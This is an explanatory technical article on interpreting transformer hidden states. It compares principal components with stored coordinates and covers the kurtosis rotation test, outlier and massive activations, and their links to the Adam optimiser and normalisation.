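# Reading transformer hidden states: principal components or raw coordinates

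## Hidden states, value vectors and the axes used to read them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a hidden state may have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

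Interpreting these numbers requires choosing axes along which to read them. The simplest choice is the standard basis, the axes in which the computer stores the vector. Reading along axis 412 then means looking up the 412th number. The alternative is to first rotate the vectors onto axes along which the data or the model's weights vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such axes for a collection of vectors, and singular value decomposition (SVD) finds them for a matrix.

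The choice between principal components and raw coordinates depends on where in the network the vector comes from. Some parts of the architecture would work identically in any rotated set of axes, while others depend on the axes in which the vector is stored.

### The residual stream, neurons and value vectors

Write the hidden state of one token as a row $x$ of $d$ numbers, so that matrices multiply it from the right. (Many papers use columns instead, and their formulas come out transposed.) The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one such row for every token in the vocabulary, and the network begins by looking up the row of the token at hand. Each layer then applies an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector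 of the same length $d$ and adds it, so that after layer $\ell$

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They say a matrix "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the hidden state, and "writes" to it when its output is added to the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use the same equation as the standard description in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, although the blocks now come in many variants.

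The MLP works in two steps. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,

$$n = g(xW_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{MLP output} = nW_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ multiplies the hidden state to produce a longer list of numbers. The function $g$ then acts on each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting list $n$ contains the MLP activations, and each of its coordinates is a neuron. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, such as 3,072 per layer for a stream of width 768.

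Multiplying by $W_{\text{out}}$ amounts to taking a weighted sum of its rows:

$$nW_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u w_u,$$

where $w_u$ is row $u$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. That row is the value vector of neuron $u$. It has $d$ coordinates, like a hidden state, and it stays fixed once training ends. The input affects only the multiplier $n_u$: a neuron at zero adds nothing to the stream, and a neuron at 2 adds twice its value vector. (Attention heads also have "value vectors", which they compute afresh for each token with another matrix, $W_V$. The shared name is an accident of the literature.) Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from $x$, but each neuron still multiplies one fixed row of $W_{\text{out}}$.

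### Vocabulary projection

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final hidden state is a sum, its product with $W_U$ is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split the logits into one contribution per component, down to single neurons, with neuron $u$ contributing $n_u w_u W_U$.

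Vocabulary projection means computing $w_u W_U$ and looking at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. If the highest-scoring tokens are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the neuron raises the probability of weekday names when its activation is positive. Any vector of length $d$ can replace $w_u$, including a stored axis (whose projection is one row of $W_U$), so the method can be used to compare axes of different origin.

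The split measures only a value vector's direct effect on the output. Every later layer also receives the value vector that a neuron in layer 3 adds, and may turn it into something with no visible connection to the vector's own token list. A clean token list is therefore better evidence about a neuron near the end of the network than about one near the start. The split also treats the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before $W_U$ multiplies it, as a constant.

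### Principal components and singular vectors

To run PCA on hidden states, one feeds a corpus through the model, collects the hidden states of $n$ tokens at one layer and stacks them as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix. Subtracting the mean of each column gives the centred data $X$. The SVD factors this matrix as

$$X = USV^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the columns of $V$ are too, and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, the singular values. The columns of $V$ are the principal components. The reason is visible in the covariance matrix of the data:

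$$\frac{X^\top X}{n-1} = \frac{VSU^\top USV^\top}{n-1} = V\,\frac{S^2}{n-1}\,V^\top.$$

The covariance matrix is diagonal in the axes given by $V$, so the data's coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated, and the variance along component $i$ is $s_i^2/(n-1)$. The first component is the direction in which the hidden states vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The tokens' coordinates along the new axes, usually called scores, are $XV = US$.

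Applied to a weight matrix, the same factorisation answers a different question. Let $W_{\text{out}} = USV^\top$. Then

$$nW_{\text{out}} = \sum_i s_i\,(n \cdot u_i)\,v_i^\top,$$

which has the same shape as the sum over value vectors, with some differences that matter. The output directions $v_i$ are orthogonal to one another, while value vectors may overlap freely. There are at most $d$ of them, against perhaps $4d$ value vectors. And what switches a given $v_i$ on is a pattern $u_i$ across potentially every neuron in the layer, where a single neuron is enough to switch on a value vector.

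One can also treat the value vectors as a data set, and the $v_i$ are then its principal components, computed without centring. Each neuron's value vector counts once, however often the neuron fires. The principal components of hidden states, by contrast, depend on the corpus, so hidden states collected from source code will generally vary along different directions from those collected from novels. The singular vectors of a weight matrix depend only on the trained weights, which makes them repeatable and quick to compute. But they carry no information about which inputs occur, and a matrix may stretch strongly along a direction that real text rarely excites.

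PCA works on any set of vectors, including the rows of a weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues ran it on token embeddings and unembeddings and found that in large models both lay mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions.

### Why the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary

Take any orthogonal matrix $R$, that is, a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so that $RR^\top = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$ on the right: $W_E$ becomes $W_E R$, $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $W_{\text{out}}R$, and the output matrices of attention change in the same way. Every term of the running sum now carries a factor $R$, so the stream holds $xR$ where it held $x$. Next put $R^\top$ in front of every matrix that reads from the stream. The MLP then receives

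$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}},$$

exactly what it received before. The same cancellation happens in attention and at the unembedding. Every neuron and every logit keeps its value, even though all the coordinates of the hidden state have changed. So the function that the network computes gives no reason to prefer coordinate 412 to some blend of all $d$ coordinates. A privileged basis, in the field's terms, is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from a random rotation of them. The architecture, at least, gives the residual stream none.

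Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotating all its matrices by a random $R$. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, and it changed by less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds. The same argument can be used to check other findings. In a random-rotation control, researchers repeat the analysis after a random rotation to see whether the result depended on the axes.

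Normalisation slightly complicates the argument. A transformer rescales the hidden state before each block, and the older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the $d$ coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and an arbitrary rotation moves that direction. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length and so unaffected by rotation. Both methods usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, but one can fold those scales into the next matrix and rotate that matrix instead. For their rotation test, Elhage and colleagues used a version with a single scale for the whole vector, so they had no per-coordinate scales to fold in.

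All of this concerns the function, not how training arrives at the weights. The stored axes are special in trained models, which is puzzling because nothing about the function favors them.

The arbitrary choice of axes does not affect PCA. If the stored data are $XR$ instead of $X$, then $XR = US(R^\top V)^\top$, so the variances and scores are unchanged and the components are the same directions written in new coordinates. Stretching the space, however, can change the components. If vectors were only added together and multiplied by matrices, one could replace $R$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $R^\top$ by $M^{-1}$, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A suitable $M$ could stretch a low-variance direction until it became the first principal component, without changing the output. In a transformer, normalisation rules out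 most such replacements because stretching changes the vectors' lengths. This makes the direction of greatest variance less arbitrary, though a direction can have high variance and still matter little to the layers that read it.

### Why neurons are different

For MLP activations the cancellation fails because $g$ is applied between the two matrices. Suppose a layer has two neurons with inputs $(1, -1)$. ReLU maps these to $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. No fixed change to $W_{\text{out}}$ corrects this for all inputs. We can still reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, multiply a neuron by a positive constant and divide its value vector by the same constant, but mixing neurons changes the function. The elementwise product in a gated MLP ties the computation to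 the stored axes in the same way.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) accordingly use the architecture to classify MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and token embeddings, the residual stream and attention vectors as lacking one. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, but there may not be a clear answer. In the paper's blinded trials, a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about only 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. A standard example, from an image model, is a neuron that fires for cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars.

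### More features than axes

Superposition, a leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, would also limit what PCA can achieve. In superposition, a model stores more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than there are dimensions, using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, and the standard basis, the principal components and the singular vectors are all orthogonal sets. If a model represents more than $d$ features, no such set can give each feature its own axis. Nearly orthogonal directions are far more numerous. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, so a model could use many thousands of them with slight interference.

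Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks that had to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. One setup had 20 features, of decreasing importance, and 5 dimensions. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA keeps the leading components. Adding a ReLU at the output made no difference as long as the features were usually active. Once most features were zero most of the time, the network stored additional ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. This works because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can filter out much of the small interference that remains.

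PCA can fail badly even in a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and vary independently with equal variance. Their contributions to the covariance add up to a multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction in the plane has the same variance. PCA therefore has no preferred axes, although the data have three definite ones.

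Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover such directions. An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer, trained on the hidden states of a larger model. In a common form it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ has far more than $d$ entries. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and at the same time penalises activity in $f$, so that a few active entries have to account for each hidden state. The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary of learned directions. They needn't be orthogonal, and there can be millions of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the limit of $d$ directions as a key reason why researchers moved from PCA to dictionaries.

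The same review also describes drawbacks of SAEs. When researchers replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE that had 16 million entries, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Like PCA, SAEs depend on the corpus used to fit them. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that dictionaries can yield interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

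### A running example

Many of the practical difficulties in reading hidden states come from a few coordinates with very large values. An artificial distribution makes their effects easy to calculate. Suppose a vector has 1,000 independent coordinates. The first 999 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last has mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, with 999 diagonal entries of 1 and one of 100.

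The last coordinate is an outlier coordinate, one whose values are far larger than the others' on most inputs or on particular tokens. If the other coordinates are normally distributed, the largest of them will usually be around 3.4 in absolute value, so the outlier is about fifteen times larger. That is within the range seen in practice, since Elhage and colleagues cite reports of coordinates up to twenty times larger than any other. The outlier's mean of 50 gives all the vectors a large shared part, so two independent draws point in similar directions. Real hidden states also show this tendency, which is known as anisotropy. Centring removes the shared part but leaves the outlier's variance of 100 unchanged.

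After a random rotation, the mean of 50 is spread over all 1,000 coordinates, with about 1.6 in each, some positive and some negative. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of roughly 1.05. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so there is still one direction with a variance of 100, but examining the coordinates one at a time would not reveal it.

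## Testing whether the stored coordinates are special

Nothing in the architecture makes the stored axes of the residual stream special, but training might. One test takes little compute and needs only the hidden states. It compares their coordinates before and after a random rotation. If the stored axes are arbitrary, the two sets of coordinates should look statistically the same. If a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, the rotation will spread them out and the two sets will differ.

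### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how heavily the spread of a set of numbers depends on extreme values. For one hidden state $x$ with coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The procedure is short:

1. Run some text through the model and record the hidden state of every token at one layer.
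2. Compute $\kappa$ for each token separately, over its $d$ coordinates.
3. Average the results over tokens.
4. Draw one random orthogonal matrix $R$, replace every $x$ by $xR$, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Compare the two averages.

You can draw $R$ by filling a $d\times d$ matrix with independent normally distributed numbers and orthogonalising its columns. Every token gets the same $R$, because $R$ represents one alternative set of axes. Steps 4 and 5 are the random-rotation control, which also works with any other score in place of $\kappa$.

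If a vector from the running example has a last coordinate of 50 and the other 999 are standard normal, its mean square is about $(999+2{,}500)/1{,}000\approx3.5$ and its mean fourth power is about $(2{,}997+6{,}250{,}000)/1{,}000\approx6{,}253$, so $\kappa\approx6{,}253/3.5^2\approx510$. (The coordinates' mean of 0.05 hardly affects this.) A random rotation preserves the vector's length of about 59 but spreads it across all the coordinates. After the rotation, a typical coordinate is about 1.9 in size, the largest is around 6, and $\kappa$ is about 3.

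Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the test in 2023, explain why the kurtosis should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. In that case, each feature points in a random direction. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw $d$ independent normal numbers and rescale the vector. So a feature's coordinates look like a sample from a normal distribution, and so do the coordinates of a sum of features. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3 whatever its variance.

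After rotation, the kurtosis of a single token with 1,000 coordinates typically differs from 3 by about 0.15, which is why one averages over tokens. Averaging helps less when the tokens share a large component, because a rotation sends that component to the same place for every token. In the running example, the shared component makes up about 70% of the squared length. When it is this large, trying several rotations is a better use of time than adding tokens.

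$\kappa$ is computed over the coordinates of one token. The kurtosis of one coordinate over many tokens is a different quantity. It can exceed 3 along almost any axis, for instance because a feature is rare or because some tokens' hidden states have much larger norms than others, so it is weak evidence about whether the stored axes are special.

### What a kurtosis of 3 leaves open

A $\kappa$ far above 3 that falls to about 3 after rotation is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a $\kappa$ near 3 doesn't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates would also look normal if the features had normally distributed activations, even with one feature per axis. A single informative coordinate can also go undetected. If coordinate 7 is $+1$ for plural nouns and $-1$ for singular ones, and the other 999 coordinates are noise, $\kappa$ is still about 3 even though coordinate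 7 encodes grammatical number perfectly.

The test also has little power against moderately large coordinates. Among 999 standard normal coordinates, one with a value of 5 raises $\kappa$ to only about 3.5. A value of 10 gives about 11, and a value of 20 gives about 83. What the test mostly detects, then, is a handful of enormous coordinates. Its ceiling is roughly $d$, reached when one coordinate dwarfs all the others, so values from models of different widths are not directly comparable. (Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is $\kappa-3$.)

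### From outliers to Adam

The test grew out of Tim Dettmers's report that some coordinates in big transformers take very large values, which makes it hard to store activations in a few bits. Elhage and colleagues looked for such coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model with a stream 1,280 coordinates wide. They called any value above 6 in magnitude an outlier. In a batch of 131,072 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that produced at least one outlier. The kurtosis of the hidden states was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

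LayerNorm depends slightly on the stored axes, but it does not seem to cause the heavy tails. For their rotation test, Elhage and colleagues built a model whose normalization used a single scale and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding was another possible explanation. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits, and a model might benefit from keeping its large features in separate coordinates. Rotating a finished model had barely changed its loss, which counts against this idea for the forward pass, but rounding could still affect the gradients during training. So the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation, so the blocks all computed in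 one set of axes and the stream used another. In the second, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models matched the baseline's loss, so a transformer does not need special axes to train well.

In both of these models, the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the shared-rotation model's hidden states back into the axes in which its blocks computed, the tails were as heavy as in the baseline. In the model with independent rotations, the tails along those axes were only slightly heavy, mainly in early layers. Outliers therefore appear along the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when all the layers use the same axes.

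That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. If we describe the weights in rotated coordinates, the gradient rotates with them, and so does the step. Training follows the same path either way. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, instead uses

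$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_j$ and $v_j$ are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for weight $j$ alone. The division happens separately for each stored weight, and this breaks the symmetry.

Adam's step depends on the axes used to describe the weights, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the first gradient is $(1, 0.1)$. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves by $\eta$ along both axes, in the direction $(1,1)$. If the same two weights are described in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient has entries of about 0.78 and 0.64. Adam again moves equally along both new axes, which in the original coordinates is a step in the direction $(1,0)$. In a transformer, each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream, so an optimiser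 that rescales individual weights can treat the stream's coordinates differently from combinations of them.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam. They had eliminated the other causes they could think of, but had not trained a model without it. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) supports the premise that Adam is sensitive to the choice of coordinates. In its experiments with GPT-2, some rotations of the parameter space helped Adam and others hindered it. However, this result is about how well training goes, not whether outliers form.

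### Adam is not the only cause

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained models without Adam. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient of each set of weights by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's averaging and division in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptivity but applies it along the rotated axes instead of the stored ones. The table gives results for their GPT-2-style models of about 130 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. "Modified" softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which lets an attention head attend to nothing.

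| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation scale | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | modified | single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | modified | single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | modified | single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 380.9 | 26.7 |
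| OrthoAdam | modified | per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first five rows directly confirm this. Like Adam, RMSProp divides by a per-weight average and produces outliers. SGD needed eight times as many steps, but with momentum it ended at a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis.

The last three rows show that outliers return even under OrthoAdam when the normalisation has per-coordinate scales. Elhage and colleagues had removed those scales, seen no improvement and concluded that LayerNorm was not the cause, but their model still used Adam. Adam and the scales each seem to be enough to sustain outliers. If so, removing them one at a time cannot rule out either as a cause. None of these runs combines SGD with per-coordinate scales, so the effect of the scales without an adaptive optimiser remains an open question.

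The ordinary softmax mostly affects the first token. In longer runs at the same size, Kaul and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of 515 for the first token and 142 for the others. The modified softmax alone lowered the first figure to 175 and left the second at 144. OrthoAdam alone lowered the first only to 446 but the second to 20. Using both lowered them to about 10 and 7. Kaul and colleagues conclude that there are two unrelated phenomena with separate causes. Their own Llama-style model fits this conclusion less well, because OrthoAdam alone barely changed either value, yet the two changes together lowered them to about 4 and 7. The combination also worked in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, where the kurtosis fell from 1,657 for the first token and 352 for the others to about 3, without worsening perplexity.

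*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) also found that normalisation and optimiser act together. He, Noci and colleagues calculate kurtosis differently, so their values are not comparable with those in the table. They first compute each coordinate's root mean square over all tokens, then divide the mean fourth power of these values over coordinates by the square of their mean square. This ratio ranges from 1 to $d$. Arbitrary axes give a value between 1 and 3, depending on how much the hidden states share a direction (about 2 in the running example).

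Outliers appeared with every kind of normalisation tested, including one with no learned scales. Removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced them. In a model of 7 billion parameters, the standard design exceeded 600 on the outlier measure, while the design without normalisation peaked below 10 at the same loss. A lower learning rate also reduced outliers, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam less adaptive. SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated parameter space fitted during training, brought a 125-million-parameter model down to 5.1, from between 26 and 61 under various Adam settings. It worked less well in a model with gated attention, which stayed at 16.7.

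He and colleagues also derive an identity that helps explain why there is something for Adam to line up with an axis in the first place. Let $X$ hold $n$ hidden states of width $d$ as rows, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\cdot\text{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2,$$

where Kurt is their version. The right-hand side consists of dot products between tokens, and it is large when the hidden states all point in similar directions. A rotation leaves it unchanged. All that a rotation can do is shift the total between the two terms on the left, which is to say between a few large coordinates and correlations among many. So the similarity between tokens has to show up somewhere, and the axes determine only whether it shows up as outliers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also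 the one where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) showed at a larger scale that training can avoid outliers, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In line with the earlier ablations, the recipe changes both the optimiser and the normalisation, replacing Adam with Muon and using a single normalisation scale. It also adds a learned projection to the embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models, and training took 2% longer.

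### What outlier coordinates do

The same outlier coordinates are large whatever the input, which led Kaul and colleagues to suspect that they are by-products of the optimiser with no meaningful content. Even if they are, the model could still use them, since a value that never changes can serve as a constant.

Outlier coordinates may be useful for rescaling. Normalisation divides the whole hidden state by its root mean square, which depends mostly on the largest coordinates. In the running example, a coordinate at 50 raises the root mean square from about 1 to 1.87, so normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates to roughly half their size. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that training depends on outliers for this rescaling. In its experiments, activations stayed small throughout the training of a 24-billion-parameter model with a learned gate that could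 do the rescaling instead. With a learned scale in place of the gate, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then faded, possibly because the scale had grown large enough to take over the rescaling.

Some coordinates in the last layer have a more specific use. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They ranked all the activations in the layer by magnitude and called a coordinate an outlier if its median activation fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

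Setting the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the model began to predict a wider variety of tokens. Zeroing 36 random coordinates changed almost nothing. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outliers, Pythia produced just 195 different tokens over the 50,000 passages, and about 30% of its predictions were "the". Its predictions were right 4.7% of the time, far more often than when only 36 random coordinates were kept.

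The mechanism is visible in the unembedding matrix. Coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state multiplies row $i$ of $W_U$, and in the outlier rows the entries tend to correlate with how common each token is. The outliers raise the logits of common words by a nearly constant amount. When Pythia correctly predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when "the" is the right answer, and the other coordinates have to outweigh this contribution. Outlier coordinates first became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000 of training, though only 11 of the 38 present at step 4,000 were still outliers in the finished model. The model was already overpredicting common words by step 500, so the outliers came to produce a bias that already existed.

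Five of the eight models follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers barely affects accuracy, and the outliers' contributions to the logits roughly cancel out. StableLM-12B loses a lot of accuracy, but its outliers don't favour any particular token. The comparison with random coordinates shows that the outliers matter more than ordinary coordinates. But random coordinates are much smaller, so testing whether the outliers matter more than other directions of equal size would require removing those directions too.

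Sun and colleagues (2024) described the most extreme values, which they named massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises their finding that the same few coordinates take huge, nearly constant values, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. Macocco and colleagues contrast these with the outliers they studied. Massive activations are about 1,000 times the mean, a model typically has four or fewer, and they are most prominent in the middle layers. By the usual criterion, none of the eight models had any in the last layer.

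Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks. With an ordinary softmax, each attention head has to distribute all of its attention over the available tokens. When none of them is useful to a head, most of its attention tends to go to an uninformative early token, the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how massive activations make this possible in Llama and Qwen models. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 is 1,000 times larger than the rest. After normalisation it becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06, so the attention block receives practically the same sparse vector whatever the text, which lets heads direct attention to that token reliably. Sun and colleagues interpreted massive activations as substitutes for bias parameters in attention, and found that they do not form when the architecture includes explicit ones.

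*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within one layer rather than building up gradually. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), one feed-forward block produces them once a single coordinate of its input passes a threshold. If that is right, the stored axes matter a great deal in this one place, although the concept involved is hardly richer than "this is the first token". Massive activations are also less closely linked to attention sinks than they first appeared. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* mentions an experiment in which weakening the gradients through part of the attention block suppressed the massive activations while the sinks remained.

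### Unusual coordinates and meaningful coordinates

None of this shows that the stored coordinates are good units for interpretation, because a statistically unusual coordinate need not carry a concept one could name. The coordinates that promote "the" are unusual and have a clear function, but they act like a constant and reveal little about the particular text. The plural-noun coordinate in the earlier example carries a clear concept but is not unusual. Large outliers can also distort other methods by dominating the first principal component and inflating cosine similarity.

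In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) test for meaning more directly. They distinguish axes that recur in independently trained models from axes that match an interpretable property, and use one procedure for both. Each target is either a unit of another model or a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They find the coordinate that correlates best with the target on one set of inputs, then measure the correlation on new inputs. They repeat this after random rotations, and again after a rotation fitted to make the matches as good as possible.

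Across 12 models from six families, the stored axes did slightly better than random ones. The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the stored axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the stored axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. For linguistic properties, the average gap ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for perceptual ratings of words (such as how strongly a word evokes sight or sound). The stored axes scored higher in all 12 models for syntax but in only 9 for emotional ratings. Brain recordings from people reading the same sentences gave a similar result, though all the correlations were below 0.1.

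The fitted rotation did much better than the stored axes on the model and language targets, and somewhat better on the brain data. A single rotation fitted to all 16 language tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. So at least one orthogonal set of axes suits these properties far better than the standard basis. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a space with hundreds of dimensions has room to give 16 properties an axis each. The comparison covers only random, stored and fitted axes, so it doesn't show whether principal components come close to the fitted rotation.

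This kind of comparison needs to control for outliers, because a random rotation mixes some of each outlier into every new axis. In the running example, the outlier would account for about 9% of the variance of a typical rotated coordinate, but if its variance were 10,000 instead of 100, it would account for about 90%. Every rotated axis would then mostly track the outlier and correlate poorly with anything else, so the stored axes would score better even if the remaining coordinates meant nothing. Standardising the coordinates first, or leaving out the outliers, distinguishes this effect from a real advantage of the stored axes.

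The advantage of the stored axes seems to be mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, at five sizes. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end, mostly late in training. They suggest that Adam may contribute here too. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and if a coordinate of the residual stream gets most of its input from a few of them, it may respond to the same things as those neurons.

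*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares nine Pythia-70M models that differ only in their random seed, and concludes that their residual-stream bases differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. A sparse autoencoder from one model fails completely on another, but after a fitted rotation it explains nearly as much as on its own model. The distance of the rotation matrix from the identity is within 0.1% of the $\sqrt{2d}$ expected for a random rotation.

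But reordering the coordinates would pass the same check. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its matrix lies about $\sqrt{2d-2}$ from the identity. For the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M, this also differs from $\sqrt{2d}$ by about 0.1%. The result rules out that coordinate 412 plays the same role in every model, but a similar coordinate could still exist under another number, where the matching procedure of de Varda and colleagues would find it. The gap they found is also small enough for both findings to be roughly true. The stored axes of two models can be related by something very close to a random rotation and still agree slightly more often than chance.

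## Computing principal components and reading what they show

The rotation that de Varda and colleagues fitted to linguistic properties did much better than the stored axes, but fitting it requires labelled data. PCA needs only the hidden states, and any numerical library can compute it in one line of code. Much of what the components show depends on choices made before computing them, so two papers can use "first principal component" for quite different things.

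### Which hidden states to pool

PCA finds the directions along which the rows of the data matrix differ most, whatever makes them differ. If half the rows come from novels and half from Python code, an early component will probably separate prose from code. Someone interested in grammatical tense would do better to sample from one kind of text.

When outputs from different parts of the network are pooled, the leading components can also reflect which part each output came from. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, pooled the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs from the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, and the leading components separated the two kinds of output.

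Hidden states from different layers of the residual stream can differ greatly in length, which causes a problem when they are pooled. Song and Zhong (2024) report in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that the average length of a hidden state in GPT-2 grows more than 100-fold across the layers. A vector 100 times as long contributes 10,000 times as much squared length, so the last few layers largely determine the principal components. Ning and colleagues avoided this by scaling every hidden state to unit length. Another option is to subtract each layer's mean, which removes the average differences between layers but not the differences in spread.

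Another choice is whether to average the hidden states before plotting. Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to all the hidden states, then averaged over passages so that only layer and position varied in the plot. Averaging produces clean curves but hides how widely individual tokens scatter around them, and a striking curve may account for little of the total variance.
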